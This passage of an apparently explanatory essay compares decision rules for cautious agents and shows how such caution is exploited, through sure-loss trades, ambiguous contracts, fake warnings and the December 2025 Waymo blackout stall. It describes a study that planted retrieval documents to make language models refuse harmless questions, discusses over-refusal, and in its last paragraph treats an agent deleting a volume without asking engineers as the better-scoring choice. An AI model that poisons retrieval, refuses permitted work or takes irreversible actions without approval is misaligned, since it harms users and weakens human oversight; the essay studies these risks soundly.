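Sims objected in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001) that max-min choice violates the sure-thing principle. An agent that applies the max-min rule to each decision separately can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

Such a loss can occur in the earlier example of the busy or quiet server, where the plan matters only if the server is quiet. Before it checks the server, a max-min agent prefers plan X, whose worst case is 5, to plan Y, whose worst case is 2. Once it sees that the server is quiet, it prefers Y, which yields 4 for certain, to X, which yields either 0 or 10.

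A trader can charge the agent for this change of mind. Suppose the agent starts with Y. It will pay 1 to swap to X, because the swap raises its worst case from 2 to 4 even after the fee. If the server turns out to be quiet, the agent will pay another 1 to swap back, because that raises the worst outcome still possible from 0 to 3. It then has what Y would have given it, minus 2. If the server is busy, X gives the agent the same as Y would have, so it loses only the first payment of 1.

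A multiplier agent that gives A and B equal weight doesn't reverse its preference. In the quiet case, at theta 20, it values X at 4.4 and Y at 4, so it prefers X both before and after looking and never pays to swap back. A max-min agent can also avoid the loss by sticking to its original plan, as infra-Bayesian agents do.

Barlevy replies that accepting the sure-thing principle is a matter of taste, and that Menahem Yaari showed in 1998 that some sure-loss trades also work against agents that maximise expected utility. An agent using the multiplier rule can make one such trade if it judges each sale by itself. Suppose it holds two tickets on a fair draw, one paying $100 for red and the other $100 for black. Together they are certain to pay $100. At theta 100, the agent values each ticket alone at about $38, so it would sell them separately for $39 each and end up with $78. It would refuse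 to sell at that price if it considered all its holdings together.

A person who knowingly breaks an axiom can defend doing so as a matter of preference. That defence is weaker for a designer, who chooses a decision rule for its results, because a certain loss is a bad result.

Sims also complained that studies of robust monetary policy examined small doubts and ignored large ones. They allowed a model's coefficients to vary but assumed that interest rates could not get stuck near zero while prices kept falling. This complaint applies fully to the multiplier rule, which can only reweight the outcomes that P allows. Sims still found worst-case calculations useful for showing policymakers which beliefs would justify a policy, so they could ask whether they held those beliefs.

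### Regret as an alternative

Leonard Savage argued in 1951 that the max-min rule is too pessimistic, and proposed minimising the maximum regret instead. Suppose an agent can repair a disk or wait. If the disk is sound, repairing yields 10 and waiting yields 0. If the disk has already failed, repairing yields −101 and waiting yields −100. The max-min agent waits, giving up a possible gain of 10 to lose 1 less if the disk has already failed. The maximum regret is 1 for repairing and 10 for waiting, so an agent that minimises maximum regret repairs the disk.

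Savage's objection is much weaker against the multiplier rule, because that rule's choice depends on how likely each case is. If there is a 1% chance that the disk has failed, a multiplier agent repairs it unless theta is below about 15.

An agent that minimizes its maximum regret can change its decision when it is given another option, even one it would not choose. Suppose plan A yields 10 if a fault is in the software and 0 if it is in the hardware, while plan B yields 4 and 5. A's maximum regret is 5 and B's is 6, so the agent picks A. Then someone adds plan C, which yields −20 for a software fault and 9 for a hardware fault. A's maximum regret rises to 9, B's stays at 6, and C's is 30, so the agent switches to B. Anyone who can add options to the agent's list can therefore influence its choice. Max-min and multiplier agents can't be manipulated this way because they value each option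 by its own payoffs.

### A small change that stops all action

Barlevy's central bank switches from a strong response to none as soon as the policy effects it considers possible include a slightly harmful one, although the switch barely improves its worst case. When the lower limit of the error e moves from −0.99 to −1.01, doing nothing works better than the strong response only if e is between −1.01 and −1, which is less than 1% of the range. If every value in the range were equally likely, the average squared miss under the strong response would be only a third of what it would be if the bank did nothing.

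Barlevy accepts that a "dire pessimist" would be comfortable with this. But anyone who wants the bank to stop could exploit it by getting one slightly harmful case added to the range, without having to show that the policy is probably harmful. The multiplier rule is less vulnerable because it weighs all possible errors, so a small change at one end of the range usually has little effect on its response.

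### Profiting from an agent that expects the worst

The economics paper *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) studies how an employer can profit from a worker's max-min choice. The employer deliberately leaves the worker unsure which of several payment schemes will apply, and the worker judges each action by the scheme that pays least for it.

For example, suppose careful work costs the worker 4 and produces result 1 or result 2 with equal probability. The worker could instead take one of two shortcuts that cost nothing, one that always produces result 1 and one that always produces result 2. If the worker knows the pay scheme, careful work can't be the better choice, because one of the shortcuts always earns at least as much. But the employer can announce that it will pay 8 for one of the two results without saying which. Each shortcut might then earn nothing, while careful work earns 4 on average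 whichever result the employer pays for. A max-min worker therefore does the careful work for no more than it costs.

The worker can defeat this scheme by tossing a coin to choose between the shortcuts, which also earns 4 on average and costs nothing. The scheme also fails against a multiplier agent that considers the two payment schemes equally likely, because a shortcut then has the same chance of earning 8 as careful work.

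*The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms* (Di Tillio, Kos and Messner, 2017) shows that a seller can earn more from an ambiguity-averse buyer by hiding some of the rules of a sale. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) describes similar results about persuasion, where the sender of a message exploits the receiver's aversion to ambiguity.

Attackers can also trigger caution that comes from training or programming rather than from a worst-case calculation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, planted documents in collections that language models search before answering. The documents made harmless questions look risky, so the models often refused to answer. The attack worked across nine models, including ones the researchers had not used to write the documents, because safety-trained models tend to refuse for similar reasons. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged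 Sword* (2024) had shown that attackers can use false alarms in safety filters to block legitimate requests.

Cautious vehicles have the same weakness. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues found nine flaws in three planning programs from open-source driving systems. Eight could keep a car from reaching its destination, in some cases because of harmless objects off the road. The researchers suggested that a rival company might have a motive to exploit such flaws. In San Francisco in 2023, activists disabled dozens of robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on the hood, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*.

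### A game of false warnings

An opponent that knows a cautious agent will stop can exploit it without damaging it. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* describes a model by Adam Millard-Ball in which pedestrians can safely step into the road because they know a self-driving car will yield. The small chance that a human driver is drunk or distracted deters them from stepping in front of other cars.

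A short game shows how doubt affects this kind of exploitation. Each day, an agent can continue or stop. Stopping is worth 0, while continuing is worth 10 on a safe day and −100 on a dangerous one. One day in a hundred is dangerous, and danger always sets off a warning. On safe days, a rival can fake a warning. The rival loses 1 by doing so and gains 5 if the agent stops.

An agent that trusts its model stops when a warning has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being real. If the rival faked a warning on every safe day, only 1% of warnings would be real, so the agent would ignore them and the rival would lose money. If the rival instead fakes warnings on about 10% of safe days and the agent stops for a fifth of all warnings, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

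A multiplier agent with theta at 20 stops if a warning has more than about a 0.27% chance of being real. The rival can fake a warning every safe day, and the agent will stop every time, even though it correctly estimates that only 1% of the warnings are real.

| Agent | Safe days with a fake warning | Warnings obeyed | Agent's average payoff per day | Rival's average gain per safe day | Days with a disaster |
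|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts its model | 10% | 20% | 8.9 | 0 | 0.8% |
| Theta at 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 4 | 0% |

The doubtful agent avoids every disaster but gets no work done. The rival can keep it from working whenever theta is below about 30. An agent that expects such opponents needs a model of why warnings appear, but even a correct model doesn't help here, because the agent already knows how often the rival lies.

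Checking warnings helps if it takes little from the agent's payoff. If the agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to learn whether a warning is real, then at theta 20 checking is worth about 8.9, even when the rival fakes a warning every safe day. As long as the agent keeps checking, the rival gains nothing from faking. For many agents, however, checking means asking a person, and an opponent can overwhelm that person with requests.

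### When too many agents ask for help

Suppose ten operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. The last agent waits 5 minutes if 100 agents ask at once, and 50 minutes if 1,000 do.

Something like this happened to Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, without any attacker. A substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout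 timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative gave state regulators the same explanation.

The cars do not use the multiplier rule, but they were cautious in two of the four senses, because they deferred to people and did not move until someone answered. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 of them stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

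Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right but incomplete. Asking for help works well when agents get confused at different times for different reasons, but a blackout confuses a whole fleet at once. A designer who estimates the number of requests from ordinary days will hire too few people to answer them.

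Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark signals no longer need to contact a person (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This removes the queue, but one mistaken or forged message could switch off the checks for every car. The fix also addresses only one kind of emergency. In November 2026, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

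The earlier examples in which asking an engineer always yields 5 assume that someone will answer. Suppose instead there is a 2% chance that nobody answers in time and the agent loses 100. At theta 20, asking is then worth about −26, while deleting the volume, with its 1% chance of the same loss, is worth −14.7. A multiplier agent that knows about this risk therefore deletes the volume without asking. An attacker who can flood the engineers with requests can make one agent stall and another act without asking.
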